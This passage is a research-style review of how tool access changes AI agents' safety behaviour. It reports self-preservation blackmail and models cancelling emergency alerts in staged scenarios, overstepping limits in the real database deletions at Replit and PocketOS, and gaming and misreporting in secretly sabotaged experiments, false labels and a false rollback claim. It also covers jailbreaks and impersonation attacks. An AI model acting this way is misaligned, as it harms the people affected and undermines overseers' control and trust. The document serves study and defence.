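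The nearest replication of the bank experiment is *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including Llama 3.1 70B and a version of Mistral 7B. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched versions with and without tools. For the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, they counted how often it made a forbidden call in the matching version with tools. Llama did so for 23% of these requests and Mistral for 29%. The other three models ranged from 10% to 52%.

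These rates are well below the peaks in the simulated bank, but they avoid the problem of definition because each request had first been refused in words. However, the requests in the versions with tools also mentioned the tools, so the wording changed along with the environment. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the failures to the tools alone.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison for more recent commercial models. It tested 11 models on harmful requests with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do this. In one condition the models answered directly, and in the other they could first zoom in on the picture, label its contents, read any text in it or run code on it. Both conditions measured whether the model refused in its final written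 answer, so a model could fail with or without tools.

All 11 models refused harmful requests less often when they had the tools. The share that GPT-5.4 failed to refuse rose from 14.6% to 16.8%. For Claude Opus 4.7 it rose from 20.8% to 25.5%, and for GLM-5V-Turbo it rose from 38.7% to 51.3%, the largest increase. The wording of the instructions explained little of this in a separate test on five commercial models, where the tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 percentage points with minimal instructions and 4.2 with more structured ones.

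None of these tools helps anyone pick a pocket, so the effect can't come from a newly available harmful action, as it might with a transfer function. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate hardly changed (34.0% with one version and 34.2% with the other). They suggest that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate in the prompt. Repeating the request and picture just before the final answer made refusals more common, which supports this explanation.

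### The format of a tool definition

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the structured format usually used to define tools weakens refusals, whatever the tools do. Developers call this format a schema, and it has nested fields for the tool's name, inputs and data types. In the paper's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% when the prompt also contained an agent's role, instructions and tool definitions.

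To find the cause, the researchers measured an internal signal associated with refusal and checked how often it was higher for a harmful request than for a harmless one. Chance would give 50%. For the same Llama model, the figure was 92.7% in chat and 74.0% with the full agent prompt. Rewriting the tool definitions as ordinary text, with the same names and functions, raised it to 88.5%. Keeping the schema but replacing its meaningful words with nonsense raised it only to 77.6%. Two other small models showed broadly the same pattern.

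In Norman's terms, this is an effect of the signifier rather than the affordance. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to associate schemas with taking action. Their evidence that format matters comes mainly from internal signals in three small models, but they also used the finding to build a safeguard. A model first judges each request using plain-text tool definitions, and the agent sees the usual schemas only if the request passes. Across four models and two benchmarks, the safeguard raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%.

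If this explanation is right, the wording of the transfer function's definition may have caused part of what Yu and colleagues attributed to the function itself, though their design cannot show whether it did.

### Refusing in words after making the call

The experiments so far compare separate runs, but Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compare what a model writes with what it does in the same run. They tested six models in six simulated workplaces, including a pharmaceutical company, a bank and a law office. Every run included tools, so the benchmark cannot show what the models would have done without them.

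Most of the requests used jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to break its rules. The researchers also varied the system prompt, which was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. They collected 17,420 usable results, including some from legitimate requests that served as controls. The table covers the harmful requests.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Forbidden call but refusal in text, neutral prompt |
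|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% |

Claude leads mostly because it uses tools less. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. These rates are low partly because, in four of the six workplaces, the benchmark counted any call to a tool that accessed sensitive data as forbidden.

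In 219 runs, a model made a forbidden call and then refused in text, even with the safety prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the message that followed the last tool call, so an agent that opened a patient database, saw what it contained and then declined to pass it on would count as one of the 219. In 167 of these runs, the agent made exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think a single call is hard to explain as exploration, but it fits an agent that looked once and then declined. The agent had still accessed the data, and a test that checked only the final message would have missed that.

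In some runs, enforcement software that the researchers had developed blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from results. With the neutral prompt, this reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but had no detectable effect on how many runs included an attempted violation. That is unsurprising, because an agent learned about the block only when a call failed, and by then the run already counted as an attempt.

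An agent may also attempt a call because of what it believes about its environment. In one run, Claude recognised a request as a manipulation and wrote that it should follow proper security practices. It then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would determine whether the user was entitled to them. The enforcement software blocked the calls, but nothing would have blocked them in the runs without that software.

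Jailbreaks are not necessary for this pattern. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduces it in open-weight models with plain harmful requests.

### Recognising a risk and then taking it

A model might make a dangerous call because it doesn't know the danger. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 recorded runs in which an agent had done something risky. They turned each run into three tests:

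- In the knowledge test, the model read a short summary and said whether the action was risky. In one example, an agent frees up space on a nearly full disk by deleting files without checking whether they are important.
- In the identification test, it answered the same question about the full record of the run.
- In the execution test, it received the record up to the point before the risky action and continued as the agent.

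The nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time, the identification test 60% to 88% of the time, and the execution test only 4.8% to 25.6% of the time. More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between identifying risks and avoiding them.

The tests were not equally hard, however. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two tests perfectly. To pass the execution test, an agent needed the highest of four safety scores from an AI evaluator. The cases also came from situations in which agents had already gone wrong. Little can therefore be concluded from the size of the drop, but models clearly did often take actions of a kind they could recognise as risky. The identification and execution tests both featured the tools, and differed in whether the model was judging the run or acting in it.

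In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also separated requests the agent could safely complete from those it could not. The leading models chose an unsafe next action in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way existed, and in 27% to 40% when none did. A $2,000 payment under a $1,000 limit belongs to the second group, since any way of completing it breaks a rule. Models whose written reasoning identified the risk generally acted more safely, but some still took the unsafe action.

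Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open-weight models. They used 60 cases in which a policy prohibited an action that the tools allowed. In 16 cases, Qwen3-32B judged that the action should be blocked but still assigned the forbidden call a higher probability than the other calls on offer. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35 cases and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. The researchers did not run the calls. When they altered the models' internal activity to push the judgement towards "block", the preferred action hardly changed, but it changed a great deal when they put an explicit "block" verdict into the prompt.

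This fits a remedy Tang and colleagues had already tried. A second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action, using a short summary of the situation, and sent back a written criticism if it found a risk. With the reviewer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, compared with 55.2% when safety instructions were added to the agent's prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, the reviewer raised the rate from 4.9% to 45.4%, so the agent still failed more than half the time.

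## Email access in staged company scenarios

An email tool that accepts any address lets an agent contact a colleague, a regulator or a newspaper. In 2025, Anthropic and others gave models email tools in fictional companies where somebody was committing fraud or planning to replace the model. The models often sent messages that nobody had asked for. Critics objected that the researchers had invented the companies, written the emails and set the choices open to the models.

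### Claude Opus 4 and the regulators

Anthropic reported this behaviour in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the tests it ran before releasing the model. The model frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement in scenarios where it had access to a command line, the users were involved in serious wrongdoing, and it had been given an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly".

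In one test, the model managed information for a simulated pharmaceutical company. While looking into a simple question from a simulated user, it found evidence that executives planned to hide serious side effects of a drug. It emailed a summary to the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector, copying the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica. It did all this in a single turn, before the user could intervene. The system prompt had told the model to follow its conscience even if this conflicted with routine procedures.

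An email tool that accepts any address lets an agent write to a regulator. The instruction about conscience was a cue for this use, though it didn't mention it. Someone who writes such an instruction is asking for bold action, but may still not foresee that the agent might email the press.

Anthropic saw similar but less extreme actions with subtler prompts. To estimate how often models took drastic steps on their own initiative, it had an auditing agent invent scenarios, supply fictional tools and simulate their output. In 414 conversations per model, a classifier found 58 surprising high-impact actions by Claude Opus 4, 45 by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 by Claude Sonnet 4. These counts are useful for comparing models, but their size depends on the scenarios, since a model can report wrongdoing only if the scenario contains some. Anthropic advised users to be careful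 with instructions like these, because an agent might act on incomplete or misleading information.

### SnitchBench

The developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench to test whether other companies' models did the same. He varied both the tools and how boldly the prompt told the model to act. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, describes the benchmark and repeats a small part of it. In the benchmark, the model acts as an internal auditing tool at a fictional drug company and reads a series of incriminating documents. An AI judge counts attempts to contact government agencies or the media, but not emails to the company's own compliance staff.

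When given the bold prompt, an email tool and a tool for writing logs, the models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs on average and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2 Flash contacted the government in every run, Qwen 3 32B in about 45% and o4-mini in just over 25%. All the models had the same tools and prompt, so the variation reflects differences between the models.

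Browne's design can also separate the effect of the tool from that of the instruction. Comparing results from bold and mild prompts, with the same email tool, measures the effect of the instruction. If the prompt stays the same and a command line replaces email, the comparison measures how much a convenient channel matters, because a model without email has to work out how to submit a report through a website. A model that could only write logs would score zero by definition, as in the simulated bank. The figures Willison gives come from one combination of tools and prompt, so they measure neither effect.

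Willison nonetheless attributes the behaviour to the instruction to act boldly. His runs do not test this, since he changed the model but kept the prompt the same. Claude Opus 4 emailed two government addresses, and DeepSeek-R1 also emailed ProPublica and the *Wall Street Journal*. But o4-mini, given the same instruction, emailed only the company's compliance and legal officers. The instruction was therefore not sufficient, and Anthropic's results with subtler prompts suggest that such strong wording isn't always necessary. The description of Willison's email tool also stated that it could send to any address, which is another signifier that the model could contact people outside the company.

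### Blackmail in the agentic misalignment study

The system card for Claude Opus 4 also described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails stated that the replacement was more capable and shared its values.

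In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. It used the term "agentic misalignment" for a model deliberately harming the organisation it works for in order to avoid replacement or achieve its goals. In the main scenario, as summarised in Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, the model oversaw all the email at a company called Summit Bridge. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down shortly and install one with different goals. In some versions, the system prompt also gave the model the goal of serving American interests. According to *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary of the study by the law firm DLA Piper, the models could use tools to send emails or interact with the simulated environment. Reading the inbox therefore gave the model a motive and a secret to use against the executive,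 and the email tool allowed it to threaten him.

In a second scenario, which Anthropic called highly unrealistic, the same executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room with too little oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. The table gives results from 100 runs per model in each scenario.

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency alert |
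|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

In a third scenario, some models leaked confidential information to a competitor.

The models used the email tool in harmful ways other than blackmail. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi's blog post on the study and the dispute about it, quotes the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, on some runs in which Claude wrote to the executive's wife about the affair and Gemini forwarded the incriminating messages to all employees. Lynch thought nobody had seen such behaviour in real use because agents at the time could often read emails but not send them, needed human approval or worked in sandboxes. Many agents now have fewer restrictions, and some with email accounts have acted in unplanned ways outside staged scenarios.

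### Later models in the same scenarios

These rates do not hold for later Claude and GPT models. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reports a replication with 22 models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, even when the prompt stated that no human would review their actions. Under the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro still blackmailed in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%.

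The replication also varied the instructions while keeping the tools the same. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91% of runs with the standard prompt, 71% when told that a compliance team would review its actions, and 9% when told not to jeopardise human safety. The safety instruction reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate from 95% to 10%, but DeepSeek Chat's hardly changed (72% without it and 74% with it).

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced the behaviour. It attributes the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. According to the paper, a model that met an agentic dilemma fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in one scenario about sabotaging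 research fits this account, as it was worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The first remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios, reduced harmful actions only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, worked just as well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

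Kutasov and colleagues also added tool definitions to safety training conversations in which the tools were of no use, and this substantially reduced harmful actions in the staged scenarios. The result suggests that a model can learn to be safe in chat without learning to be safe when it has tools. This may help explain why models in the experiments on payment and other tools refused less once they had the tools.

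A low blackmail rate can also mean a model has learned to handle this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios and almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in all 100 runs.

Recognising a test can affect what a model does. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being evaluated. The researchers had asked it to consider which was true. Both rates are below the 96% recorded without that request, so asking probably lowered the rate too. The model's own conclusions also determined the groups, which may therefore have differed in other ways. In a later experiment, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal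 representation of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

### Four kinds of failure in summer 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) covers newer models and new scenarios. In most of the tests, an AI auditor played the other people and simulated the software. The table shows what the agent could access and how often it failed, mostly in 20 runs per model.

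| Failure | What the agent had | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging a training run at an AI lab | Code, experiments and staff messages | Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 1, ten other models in none |
| Tampering with records to hide a founder's payment to himself | The founder's laptop, including files and messages | DeepSeek V4 in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none |
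| Giving a false label to another model's behaviour | A choice between two labels | Claude Mythos Preview in 85.6% of 90 calls, GPT-5.5 in 11.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1% |
| Coaching an employee to disclose confidential information | Workplace chat, internal email and research files | No rate for coaching; agents disclosed information directly in at most 3 of 20 runs |

In the sabotage scenario, Gemini objected to an experiment on another model, and the project lead restricted its right to post in a discussion channel. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it secretly replaced a file so that the experiment had no effect, then reported success. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 made opposite mistakes with the same tools. In some runs it helped the founder mislead investors, and in others it warned the investors from his laptop without permission.

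The coaching case shows that an agent with no working tool for reaching outsiders may reach them through a person in its environment. Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, worked for a fictional safety team at Anthropic and found that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It complained to the team lead and then to the company's leadership, who told it to drop the matter. After the launch, Atlas tried to email an outside audit team, but the system blocked the message. It could read a chat channel shared with other companies but not post there. Atlas then gave the evidence to Jenny, a worried junior employee who could post there, and drafted a harmless-looking question, which she posted.

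Lynch and colleagues told the auditor never to suggest outside disclosure, so the plan came from the model. But the scenario made the audit team and the shared channel easy to see. The researchers also adjusted the scenarios against particular models to find interesting failures, and they warn that the rates do not rank the models fairly. Earlier versions with a more active employee led Claude Opus 4.5 to disclose information more often.

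### The case against staged scenarios

Researchers can design a test so that an agent has only one effective action and finds the reason for taking it in the same inbox it would use to act. The result may then depend more on the scenario's design than on the model's general tendencies.

Lynch wrote, in comments that Zvi quotes, that he went through hundreds of prompts before he could trigger blackmail in Claude. His team removed alternatives by making the chief executive unreachable, having employees' appeals to the executive in charge fail, and setting an imminent deadline. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, and that the company's original scenario left only blackmail or accepting replacement. The researchers measured the high blackmail rates after removing the options the model preferred.

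The motive and the secret were also unusually easy to find. A real inbox might hold thousands of unrelated messages. Anthropic itself raised the possibility of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's principle that a gun on stage must eventually go off. A model may infer from the emails that it is supposed to use the affair, and so read nearly every message as a cue for blackmail.

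Critics also pointed to a line in the system prompt that told the model to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals. Zvi reports a test suggesting that the self-preserving behaviour depended on this line, but Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without it. The blogger Nostalgebraist, a severe critic of the study, rewrote the scenario to resemble an ordinary product change. Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself, which surprised Nostalgebraist, but the line did affect its behaviour in this version.

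Nostalgebraist's main objection was that nobody had explained which real situation the scenario stood for. The rate of blackmail in practice is the probability that an agent meets such a situation multiplied by the probability that it then blackmails. A staged test estimates only the second probability. If, hypothetically, one run in 100,000 resembled the scenario, a 96% blackmail rate in the test would mean about ten cases in a million runs.

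Commercial motives add to the suspicion. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, commented on the Atlas case in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026). He said researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and argued that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as very dangerous.

### What the tests can still establish

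Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that the purpose was to show that such failures exist. As Zvi summarises his argument, safety training should have prevented blackmail even in an unrealistic setting, and it did not. Hubinger accepted that the model might be following the pattern of a fictional story but did not think this excused the behaviour. A threat sent through a working email tool reaches a real person, even if the model was following such a pattern.

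*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post defending the study, emphasises that results were consistent across developers. It puts every model above 80%, though DeepSeek-R1 was at 79%. Lynch also found that prompts written for Claude worked unchanged on other companies' models. But this consistency is weak evidence against the critics, because a scenario that leaves no alternative could lead very different models to the same action.

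The differences between models are better evidence. In the server-room scenario, Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert, while DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs. Later Claude and GPT models almost never blackmailed in a scenario where their predecessors usually had. If only the staging mattered, all models would have similar rates. The staging and the model both mattered, as in Lewontin's argument about interacting causes, so a blackmail rate applies only to a particular model in a particular scenario.

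### Fair control conditions

A fair control changes one part of the scenario and keeps the rest. For the blackmail test, researchers could use the following versions.

| Change to the scenario | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A decision-maker answers emails and can delay the replacement | Whether the model still blackmails when a harmless action might work |
| A compliance officer investigates complaints | Whether the model uses an escalation channel first, and what it does if the answer is no |
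| The replacement plan disappears but the affair remains | Whether the model uses a secret simply because it has found one |
| Hundreds of ordinary emails surround the important ones | How much the result depends on the secret being conspicuous |
| The model can read emails but not send them | Whether it recommends blackmail in words or looks for another route |

Researchers have run controls of this kind in some of the scenarios. For the server-room test, Anthropic removed every reason to want the executive dead and excluded from its results any model that still cancelled the alert in more than 1% of runs. The reported cancellations therefore did not come just from a habit of using whatever tool was available.

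The false-label experiment is the clearest test of whether models behave better when they have a harmless alternative. Each model read transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, then had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant". The prompt explained that developers would use the "non-compliant" examples to discourage such refusals in future models. When Lynch and colleagues added an option to decline, false labels fell from 85.6% to 4.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, from 74.4% to 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 82.2% to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the failures had therefore depended on the forced choice, but some remained even when the model could easily have avoided them. Motive also mattered, because Claude Opus 4.8's false labels fell to 3.3% with only the two original labels when it was told that developers would instead discourage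 the behaviour labelled "compliant".

The stated chance of detection also affects how often models act harmfully. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested three models on a version of the blackmail scenario and varied the audit probability stated in the system prompt from 0 to 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose.

Other scenarios leave several plausible actions open from the start, so they can show which one a model prefers. In one from *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a model is asked to improve a company's funding email and discovers that the main client uses the product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes adds its concerns to the email, sometimes refuses and sometimes improves the email as asked.

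The Atlas scenario included an escalation channel, and agents directly disclosed confidential information in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models. This is far below the rate of government contact in SnitchBench, but the models, prompts and evidence also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much the channel helped. The scenario blocked outside email, but Atlas found a person to post for it, so the scenario was not a clean control either. A test without an email tool therefore has to record both the agent's tool calls and what it asks people to do.

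## Assistants with shell access, email accounts and standing credentials

The companies in the blackmail and whistleblowing tests were fictional, but people have also given agents real mailboxes, shells and databases. These agents often have standing credentials, which are passwords or access keys that stay valid until someone revokes them. Some of the agents disclosed private information or destroyed data their owners needed. Broad permissions explain much of the damage when agents deleted company databases, but much less about leaks during routine office work.

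### The Agents of Chaos study

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to six agents on a live server and trying to break them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes sixteen cases from the study, including five in which the researchers' attempts failed.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a language model to messaging services, long-term memory, tools and a scheduler. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. An owner set up and controlled each agent, but other people could also message it.

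OpenClaw stores an agent's memory and operating instructions in text files and adds them to the prompt on every turn. The agents could edit these files. Shapira and colleagues also gave them unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, which is more than OpenClaw allows by default. Against OpenClaw's security advice, they let untrusted people message the agents directly. The study therefore shows what can go wrong in a loosely configured system, but the researchers did not try to estimate how often it does.

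The agents rarely used the scheduler to work independently. It woke each agent every 30 minutes and let it plan its own jobs, but the agents kept asking their owners for instructions. However, when a researcher asked an agent called Ash to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

### Wiping an email client to delete one message

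A researcher named Natalie, who was not Ash's owner, emailed Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash revealed in a public Discord channel that a secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie then asked Ash to delete the email.

Ash could read and send email but had no tool for deleting it. When Natalie rejected its partial solutions, it looked for other methods and found it could reset the email software on its machine. It called this the "nuclear" option and asked her twice to confirm. She approved both times, and Ash carried out the reset.

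The reset cut Ash off from its mailbox, and Ash's owner, Chris, had to reinstall the software. Ash had reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the mail provider's website, where Chris could see it. Ash had not worked out that the software on its machine only gave access to a mailbox stored elsewhere.

A delete function would have met the request, and a more limited shell would have prevented the damage. But Ash also showed poor judgement by asking Natalie for approval twice and never asking Chris, who had set up the account. A careful human assistant with the same access would probably have asked Chris or suggested that Natalie change the password.

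### Two answers from the same mailbox agent

Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner called Danny. The researchers had planted Danny's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in ordinary emails. A researcher named Aditya, posing as a colleague with an urgent deadline, asked Jarvis for a list of recent emails and then for their contents.

Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but disclosed it when Aditya asked for the whole email. It used the email tool for its normal purpose, reading messages, but passed their contents to a stranger. Jarvis had no reliable information about who Aditya was or what Danny would let him see. A careful human secretary who also lacked this information would have checked with Danny before sending anything.

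Aditya then claimed that the bank account number in one email was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct it. The email interface offered no way to do this, but the mail server kept its data on storage that Jarvis could reach, so Jarvis could have changed the stored message directly. Aditya pointed this out and argued that the designers must have shared the storage for this purpose. Jarvis refused despite several attempts to persuade it, and said it would work with email only through the proper interface.

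The model, the permissions and the person asking were the same in both cases, so broad access alone did not determine what Jarvis did. The requests differed in how harmful they looked. Altering a bank record is plainly suspicious, whereas forwarding an email is a normal part of an assistant's job. In other cases, too, agents generally did what strangers asked unless the request looked harmful.

### An impostor in a new channel

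A researcher who had been asking Ash for sensitive information changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID did not match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its own suspicions there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner.

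On the impostor's instructions, Ash deleted the contents of its memory and configuration files, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. Ash had file tools partly so that it could update its own memory, and the impostor used them against the owner.

People also fall for impersonation, but someone who had just turned an impostor away would remember doing so when the same person approached them in another room. Ash could not remember, because the harness kept the two conversations separate. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without such IDs. Making the configuration files read-only would have limited the damage even if Ash still believed the impostor.

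### Replit and the shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of the software community SaaStr was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs at a user's request. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Replit used a single database for both development and the live app, which Lemkin had not realised. Developers often erase and rebuild test databases, but here the same commands destroyed real records. According to SaaStr, the agent ran them after its queries came back empty.

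Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce the freeze, so in Norman's terms it was a convention without a physical constraint. A careful developer would have obeyed it, so the agent's judgement was at fault, but separate databases would have protected the live records anyway.

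After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception but acknowledges that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that included database changes. Ignorance therefore explains the false statement at least as well as an intention to deceive does.

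Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation has limits, because an app may use a different database if the developer has added their own connection to one, according to Replit's current documentation.

### PocketOS and a token for web domains

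On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account, written before the data was recovered.

The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the hosting company Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. With a single call, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database and its backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds and left him with a three-month-old backup.

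Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious.

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the programming interface.

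When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane presents this as a confession. The explanation is plausible, but the agent produced it afterwards in response to an accusation, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

Abdelwahab argues that a human who runs a command knows why they are running it and understands that live and test systems differ, while an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift. A careful engineer could easily have made the same mistake about the token, as Crane himself did, but would probably have asked before using a key from an unrelated file to delete storage, especially as the project's rules prohibited unrequested destructive commands. Crane concludes that written rules are only advice, and that tokens and APIs have to enforce the limits.

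### A deletion that a person had approved

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted the live system of his course platform, DataTalks.Club, with a command he had seen before it ran. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. Claude advised him to keep the website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

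The state file was on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped this and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer. Claude unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Claude then proposed having Terraform remove everything Terraform had created. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the command run, and it destroyed the platform's servers, database and visible backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found another copy of the database and restored it 24 hours later.

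Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened after the missing file was back. By then, the same command that would earlier have removed a few duplicates could remove the whole platform.

Grigorev writes, "This incident was my fault". He had the same access as the agent and found its proposal reasonable, so human approval alone was not enough. He needed to see a list of what the command would delete. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and has turned on deletion protection.

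### Leaks during ordinary requests

The *Agents of Chaos* researchers were trying to cause harm, whereas the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents mishandle sensitive data when users make ordinary requests. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for three unnamed large models.

Each institute designed six tasks. In one task, an agent used predecessors' files to welcome new employees, and those files also contained passwords and health information. In others, it booked a flight, wrote public help articles from customer support records, or moved settings from a private code repository to a public one. The tasks tested whether agents recognised sensitive data, considered who would receive it, followed company policy, used no more information than necessary and stayed within the relevant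 systems.

Both institutes ran all twelve tasks on their own software, ten times per model. Another model played the user and scored each run against yes-or-no criteria. When people checked a sample, they agreed with its scores on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The table shows the share of runs that met every safety criterion that could be scored.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
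|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| B | 100% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

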